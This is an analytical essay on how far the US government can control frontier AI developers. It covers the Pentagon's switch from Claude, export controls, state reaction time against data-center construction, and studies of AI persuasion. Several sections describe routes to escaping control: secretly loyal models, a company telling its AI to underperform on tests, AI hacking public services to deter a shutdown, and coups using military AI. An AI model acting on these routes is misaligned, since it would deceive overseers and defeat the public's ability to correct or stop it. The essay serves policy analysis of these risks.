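| Expected gain | $160 million | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| Monthly loss without its AI | $5 million | $400 million | $400 million |
| Months needed to replace it | 2 | 7 | 1 |
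| Cost of acting | $10 million | $2.8 billion | $400 million |
| Is the threat credible? | Yes | No | Yes |

The firm in the middle column can safely refuse as long as officials would need more than two and a half months to replace it. It may not know when they can do it faster, so it could easily misjudge whether refusing is still safe.

Officials may carry out a threat even when it costs more than this company's compliance is worth, because other companies are watching. If an unpunished refusal would encourage those companies to reject later demands worth $3 billion, the government in the middle column would have $4 billion to gain at a cost of $2.8 billion. Officials who think the AI could cause a catastrophe may also accept a much higher cost, since preventing one could be worth almost any amount. And the official who makes the decision may not be the person most affected by it. For example,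 a defense secretary can order the military to stop using a model that thousands of analysts depend on.

### How the Pentagon replaced Claude

Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who wrote the case for blacklisting Anthropic, later said the department had made a mistake by being "solely reliant on one model". According to *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic was the first frontier developer to put its models on the government's classified networks. Agencies used Claude for work including intelligence analysis and simulations. Claude was also part of Maven, a system run by the software company Palantir that helps the military sort and analyze intelligence.

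The Pentagon took about seven months to remove Claude, missing a 180-day deadline that ran out at the start of September. On September 10, Michael said that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). In early October, *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (Prensa Libre, 2026), a BBC report, said that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools. The Korean news site iNews24, summarizing the BBC's reporting, attributes the delay to the number of systems that contained Claude.

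The Pentagon kept using Claude for those seven months while it installed the replacements, and Anthropic couldn't switch the model off remotely. The government could therefore punish a company it relied on with much less disruption to its own work. A developer whose model ran only in its own data centers could cut the government off first, although that would probably provoke harsher measures.

It is hard to tell how much the military lost by switching. Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and found xAI's Grok much faster, but he had led the dispute and had reason to praise the replacements. Another official told Vincent that Claude on a home computer could do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. That difference reflects the Pentagon's systems more than the models, since the official could not build agents or connect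 the AI to an email inbox on GenAI.mil, the department's own AI platform.

The Pentagon now has several suppliers, so it can drop any one of them more easily. It would still have trouble if they all refused the same use, such as running weapons without human control.

### Costs that a second supplier may not remove

A second supplier helps less when one company has the best model for a task. In June, parts of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and breaks codes, lost access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute*). An administration official had said that no other company's model was as dangerous as Mythos, which implies that the NSA had no equal replacement. According to VandeHei (2026, *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*), the NSA is the only federal agency with the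 expertise and staff to test the top models for dangerous abilities. The government's dispute with Anthropic therefore made work harder for the agency it most needed to assess the company's models.

Competition can also reduce what the government gains by acting. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (Cody, 2026) argues that the June order was difficult to sustain because comparable abilities remained available elsewhere. Rivals make a developer easier to replace, which helps officials who want to punish it, but officials who want to keep a dangerous ability out of circulation have to deal with every company that has it.

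In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) wants Washington to have options between those two extremes. Under the rule above, smaller measures would make threats more credible. A company may doubt officials would shut down a model many Americans use, but it could well believe they would restrict one feature for a week.

Since Anthropic's share offering in November, a measure against the company would also hurt public investors. At the $1.4 trillion valuation Anthropic was aiming for, a 10% fall in its share price would cost shareholders $140 billion. Nobody yet knows how much of that would fall on pension funds. Large American fund managers report their shareholdings quarterly, and the first reports since the offering are due in mid-February 2027. The loss to any one saver would probably be small. A pension fund with 2% of its money in Anthropic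 would lose 1% of its value if the shares halved.

Anthropic's suppliers could lose money too, since it has committed to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on computing. If Anthropic failed, Amazon and Google could limit their losses by renting the chips to another developer, but that wouldn't help Anthropic's shareholders. Washington took its harshest measures against Anthropic before the company's public offering, and it may be more cautious now that voters can own the shares.

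Rivalry with China is another reason for restraint. In September the Speaker of the House of Representatives warned that sharp limits on AI could leave China ahead (Digital Journal, *US House Speaker warns curbing AI too sharply could leave China ahead*, 2026). By some estimates, Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones. If officials stopped one leading developer for 90 days, a second American company could preserve most of the country's lead, but stopping all of them for that long could erase it. Officials can therefore punish one company more easily than they can slow the whole industry, even though slowing the industry would do more about a danger that every company's models share.

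### Requests, threats and orders

A government loses almost nothing by making a request unless the company refuses. In June, Anthropic reportedly refused a request to withdraw Fable 5 but obeyed the written order that followed.

Michael has since used that episode as a warning. In October he vowed to use export controls and other executive powers against companies that don't cooperate (The Information, *Pentagon's Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don't Cooperate*). He also mentioned enforcement by the Justice Department (Stan 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*). He said Anthropic was under export controls within two hours of refusing to pull its model. By Anthropic's account, the letter came nearly three hours after the deadline, so he may have slightly overstated the government's speed.

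Michael's threat is fairly credible because export controls do the government little harm if it exempts itself. Lutnick's partial reversal in June gave federal agencies access to Mythos 5 before the public got Fable 5 back. But officials have a reason to threaten controls more often than they impose them. No court has ruled on whether a foreigner's use of an American model counts as an export, and if the government lost that case, Michael's threat would be much less credible.

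The government had more success when it privately asked AI companies to pause work on mathematics that could help break encryption, which keeps bank transfers and messages secret. VandeHei reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told officials they were making unexpectedly fast progress on this work. They had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked for the pause partly because intelligence officials feared that China might steal the results.

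Two unnamed sources in a Reuters report said all three companies had paused (Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*, 2026). Anthropic's work had been on hold since October, and Google's had nearly stopped in November. VandeHei is less certain that every company complied. Anthropic and OpenAI did not mention a pause in their joint statement on December 5 (Anthropic, 2026). They said they had restricted access to their findings and were adding safeguards to commercial and internal models. They also endorsed the view that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

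The statement doesn't contradict the reports, since a company can pause its research and still think the pause is a mistake. But it shows a weakness of private requests. Hardly anyone outside a company can see whether its researchers have stopped working on a mathematical problem.

The companies had several reasons to agree to the request. They had reported the weaknesses to the government themselves, and the research brought in little revenue compared with a product like Fable 5. OpenAI's Sam Altman said on a podcast that the government was right to decide how such sensitive work should happen. The companies also knew what had happened to Anthropic in June, so the request may have worked partly because it sounded like the first step towards an order.

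One of the Reuters sources said the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months. That is about two-thirds of the estimated 90-day lead over China, though the delay affected only one field of research. The government also had no second supplier to turn to, because its request covered the leading American companies together.

The NSA is now considering stricter rules, under which researchers doing sensitive cryptography work might need security clearances and the agency might see important findings first. Since foreigners normally can't get clearances, the companies would have to seek exemptions or exclude many of their own experts. Reuters could not establish whether the rules would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. Independent security expert Christopher Soghoian expects them to fail because foreign companies could do the same research. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly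 over math," he said. The government's attempt to control encryption programs in the 1990s, which included investigating PGP's author, supports his view. But a discovery that takes a frontier model and a lot of computing power is harder to reproduce than a program that anyone can copy, so a pause might still gain some time.

Officials face fewer consequences when they make requests in secret. VandeHei reports that the administration has privately rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, without the lost customers and lawsuits that followed the June order. The cryptography dispute caused the government more trouble once it was public. In early December the NSA urged organizations to upgrade their encryption immediately, while the government said in a separate statement that there was no immediate and widespread threat. Bitcoin plunged. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and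 Kay, 2026) reports that by December 5 a US official was assuring people that "the world is not ending".

### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4, President Trump announced a task force to coordinate the administration's work on AI. Stan (2026), in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, notes that the task force has no statutory authority, so it cannot fine companies or give them orders. Its members can do both through their own agencies. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs the force and oversees the NSA. The other leaders are Michael; Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal government's personnel office. The vice president and the defense and Treasury secretaries are also members, according to Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*.

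The Super Intelligence Force adopted its charter on October 15. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that this gave it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI. The force agreed to commission a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biological risks and the control of AI models. It discussed no new laws or rules at the meeting.

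The force's first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The force's leaders warned AI companies that they would not tolerate late reports of such incidents or inadequate responses. Michael is building a system for companies to report hacks, jailbreaks and similar problems. The force also oversees an accord that AI executives signed in September, which Trump calls "morally binding". The accord appears to have no legal penalty, so the threat of export controls is one of the few things that could make a company keep to it.

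Divisions within the administration make such threats harder to judge. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the president's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, have encouraged some oversight, including voluntary reviews of new models. David Sacks and Michael worry that regulation would slow development and reduce competition. Michael opposes some general rules but is willing to use export controls against a particular company. That combination gives officials a lot of freedom and companies little idea of what they must do to avoid being targeted.

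A company threatened by one official can ask another for help. In September, the Milwaukee Sun's *Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk, official says* reported that Michael had restated the designation a day after Commerce Secretary Lutnick commented on Anthropic. Kupor denies that differences among officials matter and says there is "no daylight between the president and anyone else" on the need to win. But a developer that expects Bessent or Lutnick to intervene has a reason to hold out against the Pentagon.

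Kupor prefers to rely on outside audits that go directly to companies' boards, and argues that these audits have serious consequences under securities law. If a listed company hid a bad audit from its investors, they could sue, so shareholders would do some of the enforcement. This would cost the government very little, but it protects investors from being misled and may not protect the public from a dangerous model.

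### Buying a stake

The government can also gain influence by becoming a shareholder. In a little over a year, it has bought stakes in 40 companies, including makers of chips and quantum computers and companies in nuclear energy and critical minerals, according to *The Invisible Hand Wasn't Meant to Be Held by the State* (Klaassen, 2026). In August 2025, the government paid $8.9 billion for 433 million Intel shares, with much of the money coming from grants that Intel had been promised but had not yet received. The 9.9% stake made the government Intel's largest shareholder.

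Klaassen calls these purchases bids for control, but the Intel deal gave the government only limited formal control, with no board seat and an agreement to vote with the board on most matters. Still, Intel's managers now have to consider what their largest shareholder wants, and officials can make their views known without a public order that Intel could challenge in court.

The same approach would give the government few votes at Anthropic. The ordinary shares together carry 49.9% of the general vote, so a 9.9% stake in them would carry about 4.9%. At a valuation of $1.4 trillion, that stake would be worth about $139 billion. Officials would get regular contact with the company's managers and, if they negotiated for it, perhaps early warning of its plans.

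A stake would also make it more expensive for the government to harm the company. If an export order cut Anthropic's value by $200 billion, a 9.9% government stake would lose nearly $20 billion in value. The stake would give Anthropic more reason to listen to officials in private, but it would also make a threat to shut the company down less credible.

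## Whether superhuman AI weakens physical and legal control in the short run

A company with superhuman AI would have an enormous amount of expert thinking to use against a government that wanted to stop it. But most government powers work by taking away something physical, such as electricity, which thinking alone can't replace. The outcome depends on whether the company could use its AI to get its own electricity, chips, money and protection before officials acted.

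### Two clocks

Suppose two clocks start on the day a company first has superhuman AI:

state's time = time to notice + time to decide + bite time

company's time = time until it can keep going without anything the government can cut off

Bite time includes the time it takes to carry out the order. The government keeps control as long as its total bite time is shorter than the company's.

The June 2026 order shows how quickly the state can act. Users lost access to Fable 5 less than four days after its release and less than two days after officials heard about the jailbreak.

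How long the company needs depends mostly on construction. The largest data centers go from empty land to operation in under two years. A large gas-fired power plant usually takes two to three years to build, not counting the wait for turbines. The chipmaker TSMC started work on its first Arizona factory in April 2021 and began volume production there in late 2024. The table shows what would happen if superhuman AI made such projects three or ten times faster.

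| Project | Time today | Three times faster | Ten times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large data center | 24 months | 8 months | 10 weeks |
| Gas-fired power plant | 30 months | 10 months | 13 weeks |
| Chip factory | 42 months | 14 months | 18 weeks |

Officials who acted as quickly as they did in June would finish more than two months before even the ten-week data center was ready. Whether they used a power cut that took 30 minutes or a service order that took five hours would make little difference, because either would leave almost all of the ten weeks for noticing the problem and deciding what to do.

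A tenfold speedup would also be hard to achieve, because some steps don't depend on thinking. Concrete usually takes about 28 days to reach its design strength, and a chip spends about three months in the factory. Suppose 30% of the time on a data center can't be shortened and AI makes the rest ten times faster:

overall speedup = 1 ÷ (0.3 + 0.7 ÷ 10) ≈ 2.7

The project would then take about nine months.

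People have already built data centers much faster than usual. xAI says it built Colossus 1 in 122 days in 2024, about a sixth of the time a two-year project takes. But it started with an empty factory building, bought its chips from Nvidia, and ran gas turbines without permits, which local officials allowed. A company defying the government would have trouble getting the building, the chips, or the officials' tolerance.

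The new facilities might not make the company independent either. A gas plant still needs a pipeline. Supplying one gigawatt around the clock from solar power would take roughly 40 square miles of panels and a huge number of batteries. The company couldn't hide a site that large and would find it very hard to guard.

### How fast AI research could go

From mid-August to late October 2026, Anthropic let METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI models, study its internal data and interview its staff. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR found Anthropic improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR ruled out growth in training compute as the cause and thought that much of the acceleration came from AI helping with the research. It found no shortage of computing power or data holding the company back.

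The estimate is rough. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives METR's range as about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace. The acceleration may also be limited to well-specified tasks that a computer can grade, with slower progress on messier work.

If overall progress has doubled, AI must be speeding up the researchers by much more than a factor of two, as Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains. Models improve through better software and through more training compute. If only the software side has sped up, it must be improving two to three times as fast to double the total. Software research in turn needs both researchers' work and chips for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, the researchers' work must speed up by the square of that number:

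speedup of researchers' work = (2 to 3)² = 4 to 9 times

Cotra raises the estimate to about ten times because faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner. Anthropic's staff informally put the figure at about 12, though people often misjudge how much time a tool saves them.

The same model suggests that automation makes a company more vulnerable to a power cut. Human researchers can keep thinking when the chips are off. But if AI does all the research, both the researchers and their experiments run on chips, so losing 90% of its computing power slows a company's research by about 90%.

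Forecasters disagree about how soon AI will automate research and other white-collar work. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives forecasts from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario. Unless developers deliberately slow down, the group expects that in 2027 a company will probably have AI so good at research that the company would rather fire all its human researchers than give up the AI. The group's simple extrapolations put the arrival of this automated researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. Its full model gives a median of February 2027 when restricted to simulations that match METR's estimate of how much AI is speeding up progress. The group also gives a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028.

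Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of that model had put the chance of the present acceleration below 4%. Such a large error makes the model unreliable for predicting the next year, although it erred by expecting too little acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within six to twelve months. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030, and many others remain skeptical.

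### How fast industry could follow

Factories would probably take much longer to change than software. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, uses government tables showing what each of 402 American industries buys from the others. He assumes that AI can do all human cognitive work and operate robots, but that nobody invents better production methods. A fully automated economy could then double its output roughly every year, or in less than two years once he allows for construction delays. Today's economy can't grow nearly as fast because new factories need human workers, who can't be manufactured as robots can.

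Full automation would take time because the world has few capable robots and few of the machine tools needed to make them. Binder estimates that economic output would take several years to double. Electricity generation would double in about four years and again two years later. Meanwhile, investors would outbid one another for machinery and construction workers.

A single developer needs far less than a doubling of the national economy. It could buy what it needed from existing manufacturers, but officials could order those manufacturers to stop. To avoid that, it would have to grow from its own factories. If those could supply 1% of what it needed, it would have to multiply their output by 100:

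doublings needed = log₂(100) ≈ 6.6

That would take 6.6 years at one doubling a year, or about eight months at ten times that speed. Superhuman AI could well exceed Binder's rate, since he assumes 2017 production methods. But his rate applies to an economy that is already fully automated, and no AI developer owns even a small version of one.

### What better thinking could replace

Superhuman AI could do some of a missing supplier's or employee's work and help the company hold out longer, but it can't fully replace either.

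| Chokepoint | What AI could replace or reduce | What it could delay | What it couldn't change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Some demand, through more efficient software | The effect of a cutoff, by rationing stored fuel | An open breaker or a closed gas valve |
| Buildings | Designers and planners | A refusal or closure, through appeals | Officers who are already inside |
| Chips | Some purchases, by getting more from old chips | Wear, through better repairs | The need for a factory to make new ones |
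| Network links | Outside experts and online tools | A block on one address | A cut cable |
| Money | Lost customers, by inventing new products | Bankruptcy, by cutting waste | A frozen account |
| Courts | Lawyers | A ruling, through better arguments | Marshals carrying out an order |
| Staff | Most of the research | The harm from an arrest | The prison sentence |

Efficient software could make the biggest difference during a power cut. In the earlier example, a 300 MW data center could run 30 MW of its most important work for 20 days on its stored diesel. If the AI found a way to do the same work with a tenth of the electricity, it would need only 3 MW and the fuel would last 200 days, so stopping fuel deliveries would be nearly useless.

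The company's AI might also be far better at breaking into computers than the government's defenders are at protecting them. It could threaten to disrupt public services if officials acted, and it could interfere with the communications they use to organize a shutdown.

People can work breakers and doors by hand. In December 2015, hackers remotely opened breakers at Ukrainian substations and cut power to about 225,000 customers. Crews drove to the substations and restored power manually within about six hours. Utility workers can also cut power by hand, and police don't need a computer to enter a building. Working by hand might delay the state by hours, or perhaps days if the phones were down too.

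An attack on public services would also give the government legal grounds it might otherwise lack. Cloud companies and banks that had been reluctant to act against a customer would have a strong reason to help. The threat is therefore most useful before the company carries it out, and only if officials believe the damage would be worse than a few days of manual repairs.

### Forethought's routes to a coup

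Forethought thinks that superhuman AI could let a small group seize power even in an established democracy, and describes three dynamics that would make this easier.

First, leaders could replace people with AI that obeys only them. Even a dictator needs soldiers and officials who are willing to follow orders. This would help a president at least as much as a company, because a president with obedient AI would no longer need a control-room worker to agree to an unlawful power cut. Inside a company, replacing staff with AI would remove employees who might warn the government.

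AI could also have hidden loyalties. An executive could tell the company's AI to make the next generation secretly loyal to that executive. Each generation would pass this loyalty to the next, until the army bought weapons controlled by one of these models. Researchers have already trained models that hide their aims until they can act on them, though in 2025 Forethought considered such deception basic and easy to discover.

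Finally, a few people could have exclusive access to the best AI. Forethought expects that a single project's AI could do more thinking about weapons in months than the rest of the world does in a decade.

From these dynamics it derives four ways to take power with military AI:

| Route | Who would probably use it | Must the military already use autonomous weapons? | Does it need a big lead over rivals? |
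|---|---|---|---|
| Military AI openly obeys one person | President or general | Yes | No |
| Military AI has a hidden loyalty | Company executive | Yes | It helps, because auditors with weaker AI may miss the loyalty |
| Someone hacks the military's AI | Whoever has the best hacking AI | Yes | Yes |
| Someone secretly builds a new force | Company executive or senior official | No | Yes |

Three of these routes are closed to an American developer for now because the military still relies on humans to fight. It uses AI to analyze intelligence and help with targeting, but human soldiers can still guard a substation or a data center. Forethought points out that a coup wouldn't require automating the whole army. Some past coups succeeded with a few battalions because those battalions could keep other forces from intervening.

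Building a new armed force doesn't require AI inside the existing military, but it takes time. In Forethought's example, a company automates its staff, earns trillions of dollars, and builds factories and general-purpose robots. When the government tries to break the company up, the chief executive orders the robots to make an army of tiny drones. Only this last step is secret, and it would come after the short run. Officials would already have seen the factories being built and allowed it, perhaps because the factories were profitable.

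A company could build a small drone force much sooner than a chip factory. Ukraine made well over a million small drones in 2024, many of them in modest workshops. Drones might keep police out of a data center for a while, but the company would still need electricity from the utility. It would have to frighten the utility into keeping the power on, or defeat an army that could destroy the power lines from a distance.

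### Depending on one company for protection

In an essay on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra describes how state control could weaken without any fighting. People will need AI to protect themselves from AI, just as police need cars to catch criminals in cars. Software developers already use it to find and fix flaws before attackers exploit them. Auditors may need it to catch AI-assisted fraud, and police may need it to stop assassins who use drones. If one company's AI were far better than everyone else's, Cotra writes that we might have to "rely entirely on Claude to protect ourselves from Claude." If that AI obeyed the company's chief executive, the effect would be like a government run by foreign double agents.

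A small lead could become a large one if AI speeds up research:

gap in months of ordinary progress = lead in months × speedup of progress

If AI progress speeds up to twice its old pace, a three-month lead equals six months of progress at the old pace, and if it speeds up tenfold, the same lead equals 30 months. That is why Cotra thinks a lead of a few months could be enough.

However, the leader might not stay alone for long. A rival three months behind would reach the leader's present abilities in about three months if its progress sped up in the same way. For the leader's AI to become indispensable in that time, the government would have to buy it, install it and come to depend on it. The Pentagon took about seven months to replace Claude with models it could already buy, and such slow purchasing makes this harder. But if the military already depended on a company that pulled ahead, seven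 months would be far too long to replace it.

Governments may not stay so slow to buy AI. In a hypothetical from OpenAI, AI makes research on detecting submarines ten times faster from 2030. A planned American fleet of 12 nuclear missile submarines would then be decades out of date before the last one went to sea. A military that feared this would have a strong reason to buy AI faster and check it less. Forethought expects pressure from rival powers to have the same effect.

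Evidence from late 2026 mostly suggests that no single company dominates AI development. Cotra writes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have been within a few months of each other for the last couple of years. The Pentagon's switch away from Claude is further evidence. But the NSA apparently had no equal substitute for Mythos 5, so one developer can lead in an important field for a while.

Public comparisons may also understate the gap. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, the forecaster Peter Wildeford points out that AI companies have unreleased models stronger than the ones they sell. They also run their AI with far more computing power than customers can.

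China is a close rival too. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks that making superintelligent AI safe would take a slowdown of many years, and that the American lead is much shorter than that. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the method for training an automated researcher and might steal the model itself. A second superhuman AI in China would end an American company's monopoly but would do little to help US officials defend themselves against that company.

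Forethought advises governments to use AI from several independent providers when they develop military systems. Cotra would require developers to train models to obey the law over the company's instructions, and to have internal controls that stop a chief executive from secretly changing this. An outside group would have to check that developers comply. Cotra is less confident about keeping several companies equally advanced, because a closer race leaves each of them less time to make its AI safe.

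### When officials notice too late

The best argument that a company could escape control is that it might prepare for months before officials learned of its abilities. The government's powers to act quickly don't help while officials don't know they need them.

METR's work on Anthropic shows how such a delay can happen even when the company cooperates. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the models Anthropic had on July 15 may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold, though it agrees that the risk of a catastrophe from them was low. METR published these conclusions on November 5, 113 days after July 15. According to Chan and Huamani, METR also found that Anthropic's public risk report in August had understated how fast progress was accelerating.

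Outsiders still can't check most of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says Anthropic removed most of the information METR had found most useful, on the grounds that it could help other developers. Mowshowitz notes that the public models alone could suggest steady progress apart from one jump with Mythos. The acceleration becomes clear only when the unreleased models are included. Ryan Greenblatt, a well-informed safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 15 to 30% this year.

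A company could hide its progress much better if it tried, for example by telling its AI to perform badly on tests. If it employed fewer people, fewer could reveal that progress. Anthropic warns that AI capable of designing its own successor "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for."

Once officials knew, they might still take a long time to decide. In June they needed less than a day, but the president's Super Intelligence Force has given itself 120 days to work out how the government should handle AI. The table shows how many days officials would have left after different delays before a company could finish one large data center, which would take 730 days at today's speed, 243 at three times that speed and 73 at ten times.

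| How the government acts | State's time | At today's speed | Three times faster | Ten times faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in June | 4 days | 726 | 239 | 69 |
| Notices after 113 days, decides in one | 114 days | 616 | 129 | 41 too late |
| Notices after 113 days, decides in 120 | 233 days | 497 | 10 | 160 too late |

The table's assumptions favor the company, because one data center wouldn't make the company independent. If it also had to build a chip factory, officials who noticed after 113 days and took one day to decide would have two weeks to spare, even if the company built at ten times today's speed. Officials might also notice sooner than the table assumes, because construction crews and satellite images would reveal the new site.

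A company that built nothing would be harder to catch. If it went unnoticed for four months, it could copy its model weights abroad, pay its suppliers in advance, prepare its lawsuits and try to win over the officials and voters who could protect it. If its AI researchers worked at ten times the usual speed, they would do more than three years' work in that time. The government could still cut the power afterwards, but by then there might be copies in other countries and much more opposition at home.

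Governments can shorten the delay much more easily than they can make a power cut faster. In September, Amodei proposed putting outside evaluators inside the leading AI companies and named METR as a suitable choice. Altman supported giving evaluators employee-like access. If evaluators reported their findings to officials within a week and officials decided in a day, the state would need about eight days instead of 114, which would be fast enough even against the ten-week data center. But the evaluators would need permission to give officials the evidence that Anthropic removed from METR's public report.

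## Whether AI persuasion could stop officials from acting

Every chokepoint depends on people, such as the official who signs the order, the utility worker who opens the breaker and the bank employee who blocks the account. If a company's AI could persuade enough of them not to act, the company could resist the state without its own power plant or chip factory. Companies already send human lobbyists to Washington, so AI would weaken the state's hold only if it were much more persuasive than those lobbyists.

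### Three groups to persuade

The company could try to persuade the few officials who decide, the many people who carry out their orders, or the public, whose opinion limits what both groups can do.

The officials who decide are easy to identify. The June order on Fable 5 came from one person, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. But if a company won over Lutnick, someone else might act instead, so the company's chances depend on how the government divides its powers. If the company has a chance *p* of persuading each of *n* officials, independently of the others:

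chance of stopping an action that needs all n officials = 1 − (1 − p)^n

chance of stopping an action that any one of them can take = p^n

If the company had a 30% chance of persuading each of five officials, independently of the others, it would have an 83% chance of stopping an action that needs approval from all five, but only about a 0.2% chance of stopping one that any of them could order alone. In practice, an argument that convinces one official will often convince another, which would narrow the gap. A government that worries about persuasion has a reason to let several offices act alone, though this also makes it easier for one official to abuse the power.

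The second formula also fits most of the people who carry out orders, because a manager can usually ask somebody else if one person refuses. Persuasion would help the company most when an order was legally doubtful, since the staff would already have a reason to refuse it.

Ordinary citizens can't cut the power themselves, but they can vote, protest and call their members of Congress. These pressures work slowly. Fable 5 went offline within hours, so a public campaign that started that day would have come too late to prevent it. A company would have to win public support in advance.

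### What the experiments found

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 AI models on 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation averaging nine minutes. Compared with a control group, the best-known models moved opinion by about 9 to 12 points. A month later, 36 to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

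Models were more persuasive when told to use facts and evidence, moving opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when told only to be as persuasive as possible. The researchers also trained a second model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would change a person's mind most, which raised a small open model's effect from about 6 points to 9. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than one point.

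The methods that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* quotes David Rand, who worked on the study: "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth." A more likely explanation is that a model pressed for more and more facts runs out of accurate ones.

Lin and colleagues ran experiments around real elections and published them in Nature. In the United States, more than 2,300 people exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Science in Poland reports that the pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, while the pro-Trump model moved likely Harris voters 2.3 points towards him. Vargiu and Nai (2025) report in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that about a third of the effect remained a month later. They put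 the usual effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than one point.

The effects were larger where people probably had weaker opinions. Views on a Massachusetts ballot measure about psychedelic drugs shifted by more than 10 points. In Canada and Poland, views shifted by up to 10 points, and roughly one participant in ten switched their voting intention, compared with one in 25 in the United States (The Star's *Studies* (2025)). An official who has spent weeks on a case against an AI company probably resembles a committed Trump or Harris voter more than someone with no firm view on psychedelics.

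The best test of AI against skilled human persuaders is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). It covers 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people, who were not told whether they were talking to a person or an AI. The human persuaders included professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours preparing and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

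| Persuader | Shift in opinion, in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching against the AI | 9.7 |
| AI limited to human speed and message length | About 10 |
| AI without those limits | About 13 to 14 |

The AI won largely by writing more. Its replies averaged 294 words and began in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to the debaters' pace, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted the shift in opinion better than the number of accurate ones did. Participants' sense that a partner had lied was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were wrong.

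When the researchers contacted participants again, usually about ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

A change of opinion doesn't necessarily lead to action. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked participants to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. In the larger of two experiments, a conversation with an AI raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. But the approaches that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures, and the fact-heavy approach produced the fewest. The effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause. A company that wanted control-room staff to refuse an order would therefore have the most success with staff who already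 disliked the order.

### From a paid conversation to a whole country

These experiments measure the effect on people who talk to the AI. The effect on a whole population a month later is:

population shift = effect × share reached × share remaining after a month

GPT-4o's results in 2025 suggest that a persuasive conversation with it shifts opinion by about 10 points, and that 40% of the shift lasts a month. If every American adult had such a conversation, average opinion would be about 4 points different a month later.

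Outside an experiment, people can decline to talk to a chatbot that is trying to persuade them. A company that ran a popular chatbot might try to get around this by slipping its arguments into ordinary conversations. Kalla (2026) tested this on 3,160 people in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. One group used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, their opinion on a yes-or-no question had moved by only one percentage point, compared with 21 points in another group after a single openly persuasive conversation.

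The table applies the formula to four cases. The shares reached are invented.

| Who is exposed | Effect | Share reached | Share remaining | Population shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, as if paid to talk | 10 points | 100% | 40% | 4 points |
| One adult in five chooses to talk | 10 points | 20% | 40% | 0.8 points |
| One adult in fifty chooses to talk | 10 points | 2% | 40% | 0.08 points |
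| Half of adults use a chatbot that argues by stealth | 1 point | 50% | 100%, while it continues | 0.5 points |

Finding 54 million people willing to listen would be much harder than supplying the computing power to talk to them. Nine-minute conversations with that many people, a fifth of America's roughly 270 million adults, would take 8.1 million hours. The 70,000 copies of the trillion-weight model that OpenAI could have run at the end of 2025 would finish in about five days, even if each talked to one person at a time. Political campaigns have begun trying AI text messages to hear from more voters and sometimes to persuade them, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*.

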